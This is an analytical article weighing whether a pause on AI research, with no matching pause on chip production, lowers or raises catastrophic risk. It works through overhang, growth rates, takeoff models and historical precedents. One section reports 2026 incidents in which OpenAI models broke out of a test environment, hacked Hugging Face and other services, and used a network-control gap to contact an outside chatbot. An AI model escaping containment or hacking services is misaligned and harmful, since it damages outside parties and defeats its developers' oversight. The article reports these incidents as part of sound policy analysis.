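# Does delaying AI research without delaying hardware make AI safer or more dangerous?

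## What a research delay without a hardware delay means

A pause on AI development halts or slows the building of more capable artificial intelligence. Its supporters want time for research into making AI systems safe, and for governments to catch up. Most of their proposals would limit research, meaning the training of new models and the search for better ways to build them. Companies would keep making AI chips and building data centres as before, so there would be more and better computing hardware at the end of the pause than at the start. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether this makes such a pause less useful, or even dangerous. The answer depends first on how hardware and research combine to produce a capable model.

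### The inputs to AI progress

A developer gives a model its abilities in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to progress. Compute means both the processing that AI chips do and the stock of chips that can do it. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, developers have increased the processing in each training run by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying chips that do more work per dollar. The amount of processing in a run also equals the money spent on it multiplied by the processing each dollar buys.

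Algorithms are the methods by which a developer turns compute into a working model. One method is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute. Better chips and better algorithms therefore pull in the same direction. Both reduce the hardware that a given level of capability requires, a point that matters to the inspectors imagined in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), who would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips as time went on. To put the two on one scale, researchers multiply them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the resulting measure, effective compute:

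physical compute = number of chips × performance of each chip × running time

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a developer has twice as many chips as last year, each chip does one and a half times the work, and new methods reach the same result with half the compute. A training run of the same length would then have three times the physical compute and six times the effective compute of last year's. If the developer had stopped all research for that year while the chips kept arriving, its next run could still have had three times the effective compute of the last one.

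The formula has no separate term for data. Data quality is included in algorithmic efficiency, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

Multiplying the inputs also treats them as independent, which is only roughly true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer that nearly all language models now use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. How much compute these changes save depends on how much a developer has, so some of what looks like a steady discovery of better methods may be a by-product of growing hardware. Chips that arrive during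 a research-only pause could therefore make already known methods more efficient. The 88 per cent is an extrapolation and concerns the past, but it is a reason not to assume that halting research would stop all gains in algorithmic efficiency.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a regulator might slow an AI company. In the model, the company divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Pausing capability research therefore frees chips, and someone has to decide whether to use them for paying customers or safety research.

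### Four policies that go by the name of a pause

The mildest form of research delay is a cap on the largest training runs. A government, or a group of companies by agreement, limits the compute that any single run may use. Companies can still do research and find more efficient methods, so the best model they can train within the limit keeps improving. Meanwhile, the chips that would have gone into larger runs accumulate or are put to other uses.

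A halt to all capability research goes further, stopping both the training of stronger models of any size and the search for methods to make models stronger. Existing models stay in service. Such a halt differs from a ban on releasing new models, which would let companies keep training models privately and learning from them.

A halt to chip and data-centre growth, by contrast, would fix the stock of hardware but let research continue. Progress would slow, probably by a good deal, but it would not stop. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separated improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. In its experiments, adding the first kind to small language models gave a combined gain equivalent to as much as 3.5 times the compute. A company with a fixed number of chips can also use more of them for training and fewer for serving customers.

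Some proposals would delay both research and hardware. The best known comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes them as wanting a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into improved algorithms.

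| Policy | Chip efficiency | Number of chips | Spending on training | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Grows | Grows | Limited for each run; total can grow | Grow |
| Halt to all capability research | Grows | Grows | Stops for stronger models | Mostly stop |
| Halt to chip and data-centre growth | Stops | Stops | Can grow within the existing stock | Grow |
| Both halts together | Stops | Stops | Stops for stronger models | Mostly stop |

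A training cap and a halt to capability research are both research-only pauses, because hardware keeps growing under each. After two years of either, a developer has more chips, but under the research halt it has roughly the algorithms it started with, give or take the effect of scale, while under the cap its algorithms have improved too. Writers who disagree about "a pause" often mean different ones of these two. A combined halt to research and hardware is a hardware-inclusive pause. A halt to hardware alone doesn't directly delay research, so it is mainly useful here as a comparison.

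The last column includes "mostly" because some research might continue despite a ban. Thinking of a better algorithm takes far less equipment than training a large model, so a ban on algorithm research would be harder to enforce than a ban on building data centres.

### How "overhang" changed its meaning

The standard objection to a research-only pause is that it creates an overhang, a gap between the AI that developers could build with the available inputs and the AI they have built. The term is older than the pause debate and first described a gap that could arise without anyone intending it.

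In October 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a conference talk on what would happen if software, rather than hardware, turned out to be the hard part of AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) sets out the argument. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on the largest machine its makers can afford. There will be little spare hardware for more copies, and the AI can improve itself no faster than new hardware arrives. If the bottleneck is instead an idea that comes late, hardware will already have improved beyond what the AI needs, so its makers can immediately run many copies of it or run it much faster. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that AI would arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

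If, as they reasoned, a late and sudden breakthrough is the dangerous kind, one might try to solve the software early or slow the hardware. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, and then asked who would want to do that.

Others took up the idea over the next few years. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) described a version in which the first AI also finds an internet full of computers to take over. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote of a "computing overhang" in which AIs copy themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom concluded that progress in hardware was on balance not a good thing, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. More hardware lets people build AI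 by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It also shortens takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top experts at nearly all mental work, so people have less time to respond. And it gives small and careless projects a better chance. Bostrom saw one possible advantage, a higher chance that a single actor would end up in control, which would avoid a struggle among several.

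All of this concerned the hardware needed to run an AI once it exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which people could divert large quantities of existing hardware to AI as soon as the software was ready. That is partly true today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute could use less than half the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest do other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

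In early 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* for reaching AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, sooner rather than later. Altman wrote that if AGI came soon, there would be "less of a compute overhang", so the takeoff would probably be slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by trial and to adapt. This is Sandberg and Shulman's reasoning, applied to policy instead of forecasting, and it counts against any pause in research while hardware keeps improving.

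If spare hardware makes takeoff faster, that supports slowing chip production at least as well as it supports hurrying research. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made this point when Altman set out to expand the world's supply of AI chips. In a later comment on the article's LessWrong version, its author put OpenAI's 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's inconsistency does not refute the argument against delaying research.

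In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In the debate that followed, "overhang" came to mean the gap that a rule creates. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman defined it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission, mainly by scaling up training. One could measure such an overhang in factors of ten of training compute. It does harm only if two conditions hold. The rule has to end suddenly or somebody has to evade it, and progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the rule, instead of resuming at its old pace from where it stopped. Stein-Perlman also noted that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, create no overhang of this kind.

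The two senses of overhang differ in practice because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on the same essay guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. A training cap widens the gap between the largest run a company is allowed to do and the largest its hardware could support. It doesn't reduce the number of copies of a finished model that the world's chips could run, which grows with every new data centre. An argument about overhang can therefore be sound for one sense and weak for the other.

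### State hazard, step hazard and what "safer" means

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk, which a pause affects differently. State risks come from being in a certain condition, and they add up for as long as it lasts. The usual example, given in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid strike, because the chance that one has happened grows with each year. Step risks come from a change of condition, and waiting does not in itself make them larger.

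Gan applies this to AI. State hazard is the monthly risk of having AI of a given capability in the world, where it can act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet.

A person painting a ceiling from a ladder faces both risks. Every minute, there is a small chance that the ladder slips, and a fall from a higher rung is worse. Climbing to the next rung adds a separate chance of missing a step. A painter who stops halfway avoids the risk of climbing further, but the ladder could still slip.

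A pause in research stops further steps in capability while it lasts, but the state hazard of existing models continues. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how quickly. The overhang objection, however, holds only if a given gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes in three months than when it comes over two years.

A research delay makes AI safer only if it lowers the total probability of catastrophe over the whole period up to and including the arrival of the most capable systems. A pause that only moves a disaster from 2029 to 2031 doesn't do this, though it would look like a success if we stopped counting in 2030. A pause that is itself quiet can still raise the total probability by making the following year more dangerous.

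A pause makes AI safer only if it reduces the later hazard by more than the hazard it adds while it lasts. Hazards can be added together, and Gan converts a cumulative hazard H into a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of one per cent a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11 per cent. In an invented example, the cumulative hazard of completing development without a pause is 0.50, which is a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. A year's pause at one per cent a month adds 0.12. If safety research in that year lowers the hazard of the remaining development to 0.30, the total is 0.42 and the chance falls to 34 per cent. If the research achieves little and developers rush after the pause, so that the later hazard is still 0.45, the total is 0.57 and the chance rises to 43 per cent.

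Which risks to include in the total is partly a matter of choice. Gan counts one catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Large-scale misuse, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help, belongs in the total too, because a pause changes how long the world lives with present models and how well it can prepare for the next ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also includes dangers unrelated to AI, on the grounds that their risk accumulates during a delay and that a well-behaved superintelligence might end them. Those dangers could matter a great deal over a delay of decades, but asteroids and the like add almost nothing over a year or two.

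Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a different measure, the life expectancy of people now alive. It compares AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, then launching it at once gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent. This calculation doesn't settle whether a given pause raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe. A delay might make AI safer but also lead to many deaths from disease that superintelligence would have prevented, and anyone deciding on a pause would have to weigh the two.

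### The position in late 2026

For most of this question's history, nobody with power was considering a research delay. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for one, though one expert thought an agreement might be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The pacing rules that Gan analyses govern how companies use their compute but don't limit how much compute there is. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have more than twice that by January 2028. A data centre of this size takes about two years to build, so if a research pause began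 tomorrow, hardware that companies had already ordered would keep arriving throughout it.

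## What builds up while research is paused and chips keep improving

When a research-only pause ends, a developer can use the hardware that arrived during it to train a larger model or run more copies of a finished one. How much either matters depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. Researchers know the rate for hardware much better than the rate for algorithms.

### Growth rates in 2025 and 2026

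The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent). For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* used an older estimate of about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's calculation takes each chip's speed from its specification sheet, and real performance can differ a good deal.

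The growth was also uneven. Price-performance rose by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The computing power a dollar buys would have grown by less than a tenth during an eighteen-month pause starting in January 2023, but would have nearly tripled during one starting in July 2024.

Epoch AI estimates the world's installed AI computing capacity by adding up sales across the major chip designers and converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By this measure, the installed stock has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. That growth will probably slow, because the capacity sold each quarter, which grew about sixfold in 2023, has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will gradually fall towards 2.5x a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*,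 written to support a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that the stock would grow only 2.25x a year, with 1.35x coming from better chips and 1.65x from making more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the stock actually tripled in 2025.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found growth of 4x to 5x a year for all notable models, for frontier models, and for the best models of each leading company. Estimates for recent models are less certain because developers seldom publish the figures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society might cope with very fast technological change, reports that the interval for 2022 to 2024 alone was 1.5x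 to 11.8x.

Most of this growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49x a year from better chips gives 5.2x, close to the observed trend.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, because nobody can count better methods the way one counts chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers it from test results. The paper puts models on a common scale of capability and treats the score as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute:

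capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other choices of model families gave factors from 1 to 50.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices to estimate algorithmic progress. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Restricting the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware leaves about 3x a year for algorithms. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. Ho's figure includes gains from post-training (the training a model gets after its main run), which most estimates measure poorly.

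MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI, published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, so its estimate applies more to latecomers than to developers at the frontier.

### A three-year pause

Suppose that each year chips do 1.3x as much work per dollar, the largest training runs use 4.5x as much compute and algorithms become 3x as efficient. The 4.5x already includes the 1.3x, because cheaper computing is one reason why runs get larger. Over three years these rates compound to:

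better chips alone: 1.3³ ≈ 2.2

larger training runs: 4.5³ ≈ 91

larger training runs and better algorithms: 4.5³ × 3³ ≈ 2,500

After a strict research halt, a developer with the same methods and training budget as before can train with 2.2 times as much effective compute. If its budget immediately rises to what it would have been without the halt, the factor is 91. If its researchers also kept finding better algorithms, which a cap on the largest training runs would allow, the factor is about 2,500.

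A factor of 2,500 sounds enormous, but AI was progressing by large factors before the pause as well. At these rates, each ordinary year multiplied effective compute by 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. To find how many such years a stored factor is worth, divide the logarithms:

years of former progress = log(stored factor) / log(13.5)

The three factors then come to about 0.3, 1.7 and 3 years. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI released about four years earlier.

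The next table repeats the calculation with current rates of 1.49x for chips and 5x for training compute. Estimates for algorithms vary widely, so the table gives the years of pre-pause progress under three different estimates.

| What the developer can use after three years | Stored factor | Years, if algorithms improve 3x a year | Years, at 6x | Years, at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips, same budget | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
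| The same share of a world stock growing 2.5x a year | 16 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Training compute back on its old trend | 125 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Training compute on trend, and better algorithms | 3,400 to 125,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A strict halt builds up less stored progress than a cap because it stops most of the search for better methods, which has supplied about half of all progress, at a rate of 6x a year. A developer that returns immediately to its old trend in training compute would come out of a three-year halt with 1.4 years of stored progress, leaving it 1.6 years behind where it would have been without the halt. After a three-year cap, the same developer could in principle be exactly where it would have been without the cap.

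The faster algorithms were improving before a strict halt, the fewer years of normal progress the hardware built up during it represents, because the halt stops a larger share of what drove that progress. Someone who thinks algorithms improve 10x a year should therefore worry less about accumulated hardware than someone who thinks they improve 3x a year, and more about any algorithm research that the halt fails to stop.

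Under a cap on training compute, companies would put each new method into the models they could still train, so people would see those gains one at a time instead of all at once when the cap ended. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates that capability would keep rising by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. On the paper's scale, 5x more compute a year adds about 0.27 units, so a cap at today's size would leave AI moving at slightly more than half its usual pace. The cap would hold back only the factor of 125 from larger runs until it ended. A rule that let researchers look for better methods but forbade them to train any stronger model would hold back the gains from better methods as well.

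A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. The table assumes that methods improve at the same rate in training runs of any size, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt this. An earlier study estimated the algorithmic gain over ten years at 22,000x. The newer paper finds that for training runs of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by present standards, the gain could be as small as 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over the same period. If new methods help mainly in larger runs, companies under a cap would gain less from them. Some of the missing gain would then appear when the cap was lifted and they used the same methods at full size.

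The factor of 125 also needs qualifying, because it comes mostly from a rise in spending of about 43 times, with better chips contributing a factor of 3.3. The stock of chips would grow perhaps 16-fold in three years if customers kept buying at the present pace, but a developer's willingness to spend doesn't accumulate in the same way. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would be about 35 times larger after three years. To train with 125 times the compute, a developer would have to take a bigger share of the world's chips, combine several sites or run them for longer. How quickly it could do so is a separate question from how much hardware has built up.

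### Why more hardware means more copies

Once training ends, the chips used to train a model can run many copies of it. If GPT-4 needed 10,000 chips to train and eight to run, which is a guess, its training cluster could have run 1,250 copies at once. If a model is good enough to do AI research, its developer can immediately have that many copies doing research.

The number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run grows with the square root of training compute. Training compute is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, while the compute for running one copy is proportional to size alone. If training always takes the same number of months, size cancels out, and the number of copies the cluster can run is proportional to the amount of data. Developers usually divide extra compute about equally between size and data, so a cluster 100 times larger trains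 a model ten times larger on ten times the data, and can then run ten times as many copies.

A research halt increases this number because it leaves developers with worse algorithms than they would otherwise have had. They then need more hardware to reach a given capability, and that hardware can later run copies. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to automate AI research needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 6x, except where a pause stops them. The last column shows the number of copies as a multiple of how many copies of today's best model could run on today's largest training cluster.

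| Path | Years until the threshold | Training compute used | Algorithmic efficiency | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2.0 | 26x | 38x | 5x |
| Three-year halt, then the old budget with better chips | 4.7 | 49x | 20x | 7x |
| Three-year halt, then straight back to the compute trend | 3.6 | 330x | 3x | 18x |
| Three-year cap, then straight back to the compute trend | 3.0 | 4.6x, with 125x available | 216x | 58x |

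A halt makes the developer reach the threshold later, but with more automated researchers. The number of extra researchers depends mainly on how fast the developer can bring new hardware into use. Under the cap, training the model takes little compute, so most of the developer's chips are spare. This spare capacity is the hardware overhang that Sandberg and Shulman described.

The world could also run more copies of existing models as a pause went on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI systems of a fixed ability that the world can run grows about 25x a year. More hardware contributes a factor of 2.5, and lower running costs contribute the other factor of ten. The price of a million tokens (the word-pieces a language model reads and writes) fell from $20 to about $0.04 in under three years for a model that was at least as good. A strict research halt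 would stop much of the efficiency gain but leave the hardware gain, which would allow 16 times as many copies after three years. That may be too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. At 4.6x a year, the capacity to run agents would grow nearly 100-fold in three years.

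More copies of an AI don't produce proportionally more research. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may make limited progress if nobody can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

### The 2023 backfire model

An essay from the debate over the 2023 open letter tries to calculate how far spare hardware and undiscovered algorithms would speed up AI once it could do research itself. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* defines capability as a sum of logarithms:

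capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Effective compute is investment (the money spent on training) multiplied by hardware efficiency (operations per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per operation). Takeoff begins when the sum of the logarithms of these three quantities reaches a fixed threshold, such as the level at which AI could do more than 90 per cent of cognitive work.

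Each of the three terms draws on a limited pool of possible improvement. Before takeoff, people use up about 3.7 per cent of what remains in each pool every year. Once takeoff begins, AI uses up the pools about a hundred times faster, apart from physical delays such as the time it takes to build a supercomputer. The speed of takeoff is the sum, over the three pools, of the amount left multiplied by the rate at which AI can use it.

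Because the threshold is fixed, when one pool contributes less, the others must contribute more. A developer that spends heavily on training reaches the threshold sooner, but with more hardware and software improvements left to find. According to the essay, leftover software improvements are the most dangerous, because that pool is large and AI can use it quickly.

The model also includes the effect of copies, whose number grows with the square root of investment, as above. The author assumes that 100 times as many copies do only ten times as much research, since they are clones of one another. So 10,000 times the investment produces 100 times as many copies, which make software research ten times faster.

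In the main experiment, developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. When the effect of having more copies of automated researchers is included, this raises the peak speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute a year. Without that effect, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28, so nearly all the acceleration comes from the additional automated researchers.

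The figure of 52 orders of magnitude a year should not be taken literally, because it is a momentary rate and the pools would run out long before a year was up. The author calls these values much more illustrative than predictive and says that only the relative increase matters. The author also calls the hundredfold acceleration at takeoff arbitrary, and the baseline's starting values and rates of use "semi-arbitrary". The author tuned these values and rates to make takeoff begin near 2040, the best guess of a more detailed takeoff model. Another constant, 1/33, which the author picked "somewhat arbitrarily", keeps the effect of copies roughly neutral in the baseline.

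The relative increase depends less on these constants than on the fourth root, which means that doubling the speed takes about 16 times the investment. If 100 times as many copies did only three times as much research, instead of ten times as much, the same 16-fold investment would raise the speed by only about 40 per cent. The author concedes that the model may greatly overstate the effect of copies, partly because later AI systems would use more compute for each task. Reasoning models have since done this by working through a problem at length before they answer.

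The author's experiments vary investment and don't include a pause. The author infers that a pause that mainly slowed software research would have a similar effect, because it would also lead to a takeoff with more hardware and fewer discovered algorithms. This inference is reasonable about the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. In the thousandfold example above, the cluster that trains the threshold model is about 13 times larger after a three-year halt than without one if the developer immediately returns to the compute trend, and slightly less than twice as large if it resumes from its old budget. By the fourth-root rule, automated research would start out about 90 per cent faster in the first case and 17 per cent faster in the second.

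In the model, a cap is safer than a halt because researchers keep using up the software pool before takeoff. The author also suggests that some work on software efficiency could reduce risk. For example, developers could reach human-level research early by running a weaker system at a thousand times the usual cost, so that the first AI researchers would be a group of ten in 2029 instead of 10,000 in 2030. But the formula bases the number of copies on training spending, so it leaves out the chips that accumulate because a cap prevents their use for training. In the example above, those chips give the capped developer the most copies.

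A commenter on the essay pointed out that the investment pool isn't fixed either. It doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips, so it would grow during a research-only pause, which strengthens the case against one. Another commenter objected that the pools determine only how fast an uncontrolled takeoff could go, and that a pause with strong coordination might help people gain control of it.

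## Whether AI would catch up after a pause

Stored hardware makes a pause dangerous only if developers can quickly turn it into more capable AI. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple scenarios for progress once a leading company is allowed to train larger models again. In one, the pause doesn't affect the underlying trend, and the company immediately jumps back to it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause makes every later model a year late. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual outcome would be somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

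Suppose a pause lasts P years, and afterwards the company recovers R years of the progress it missed, taking T years to do so. Then:

lasting delay = P − R

speed during catch-up, compared with normal = 1 + R / T

R equals P if AI catches up fully, and is zero if progress resumes at the old rate. For the three-year halt in the last section, R was about 1.4 years if the company returned to its old trend in training compute. If the company recovered those 1.4 years in three months, AI would advance at 6.6 times its normal speed. If the recovery took two years, the speed would be 1.7 times normal, which people might not notice as a jump.

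A company that paused alone would keep its lead over its rivals if it caught up fully afterward, but if it only resumed progress at its old rate, its rivals would gain the whole length of the pause.

Stein-Perlman suggests deciding between the models by asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a system trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was the main limit, and compute accumulated during a pause would quickly restore lost progress. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the 2018 system would have performed like one trained four years later with about an eightieth of the compute. That is a large handicap, though the system would still have been far ahead of anything else in 2018.

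### How a pause would end

A jump would happen only if the limit on training ended suddenly or somebody evaded it. A law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough. Stein-Perlman therefore advises anyone designing a limit on training compute to plan what follows it, such as a limit that rises gradually or safety tests for each large run.

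Governments seldom lift bans all at once. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. When the halt ended a year later, strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives human cloning as an example of a ban that may never end. But the pressure to lift an AI pause would be much greater, because the AI industry would be waiting to use equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and human cloning had no such industry behind it.

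Some current proposals include a slow restart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and seek an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. The closer China was, the faster they would have to go, so a gradual restart is likely only if the United States has a comfortable lead.

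### What slows the return

Even if the pause ends suddenly, a company can catch up immediately only if it can use far more compute at once, 125 times as much in the three-year example. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next one. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the company did a 10^27 run a year earlier, though by an unknown amount. A 125-fold increase is about two tenfold steps. If each step took four months, a developer would recover the 1.4 years in eight months, and AI would advance at about three times its normal speed during those months.

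The larger run also needs about 11 times as much data, if developers divide the extra compute in the usual way. Part of that data normally comes from AI models. People's conversations with chatbots show developers where their models fail, and capable models can write training material. During a halt, existing models would keep producing such data, but developers would have no stronger models to produce better data.

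A pause also interrupts feedback loops in funding and engineering. Better models bring in revenue that pays for the next ones, and they attract researchers and help them work faster. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, argues that a pause would also slow the development of software for very large training jobs and the gathering of skilled people in one place. A developer can't always catch up on these in parallel, because it may have to hire the engineers before it can write the software, and write the software before it can find out what breaks at the larger scale.

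How many researchers the field loses depends on how long people expect the pause to last and whether companies give their staff other work. A commenter on the 2023 essay doubted that fewer people would enter the field unless a pause lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a company moves staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. That helps safety work, but leaves the company with an experienced team that could return to capability research within weeks.

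These obstacles are strongest after a complete halt to research. Under a cap on the largest training runs, engineers keep training models, researchers keep testing new methods, and companies keep earning money from better products, but they get no experience with runs above the cap. The full catch-up model therefore fits a cap better than a halt.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

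OpenAI stopped part of its research twice in 2026 while its chips stayed in place. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

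OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It checked each job individually before letting it resume, and some needed changes first. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also added monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored model activity, which left less hardware for making models stronger. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* that Sam Altman expected the next releases to arrive on time but later ones to slip.

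The September pause was broader. A research model had found a gap in its network controls and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates as 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI did not continue training the model involved but planned a new run with better alignment methods. The pause therefore set work on that model back by more than eleven days, because OpenAI also gave up the training it had already done. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes the offline environments it built before resuming.

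Both cases show that a company can stop its most advanced training without shutting down everything else, and that it may restart in stages, with new safeguards that slow it down. They can't show whether hardware accumulated during a pause causes a jump in capabilities afterwards, because little accumulates in two weeks. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5x a year, it grows by less than 4 per cent in that time. Rivals also kept working, and neither staff nor investors had reason to think that OpenAI would stop for good. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much delay a pause caused. Some readers Liu quotes suspected that a company might give safety as its reason for pausing when a training run was going badly.

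### Heninger's search for precedents

There has been no long AI pause to study, so in 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for similar cases in other technologies. Heninger wanted cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving, and the better inputs then produced rapid growth back to the old trend. Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record costs and production over time.

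The nearest match was the land speed record. Between 1920 and 1940 the record rose along a fairly clear trend. Then the Second World War moved industry to other work. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, or raised it much until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and then progress stopped again.

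The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, stalled, and then rose quickly back to the trend, which looks more like a catch-up on the graph. The stall came from the difficulty of the next design, not from an outside event. Earlier generations of cable had each needed one major design change, but the step from the third generation to the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators improved unevenly for similar reasons. Because these examples concern difficult inventions, they are weak evidence about what happens when a government lifts a rule.

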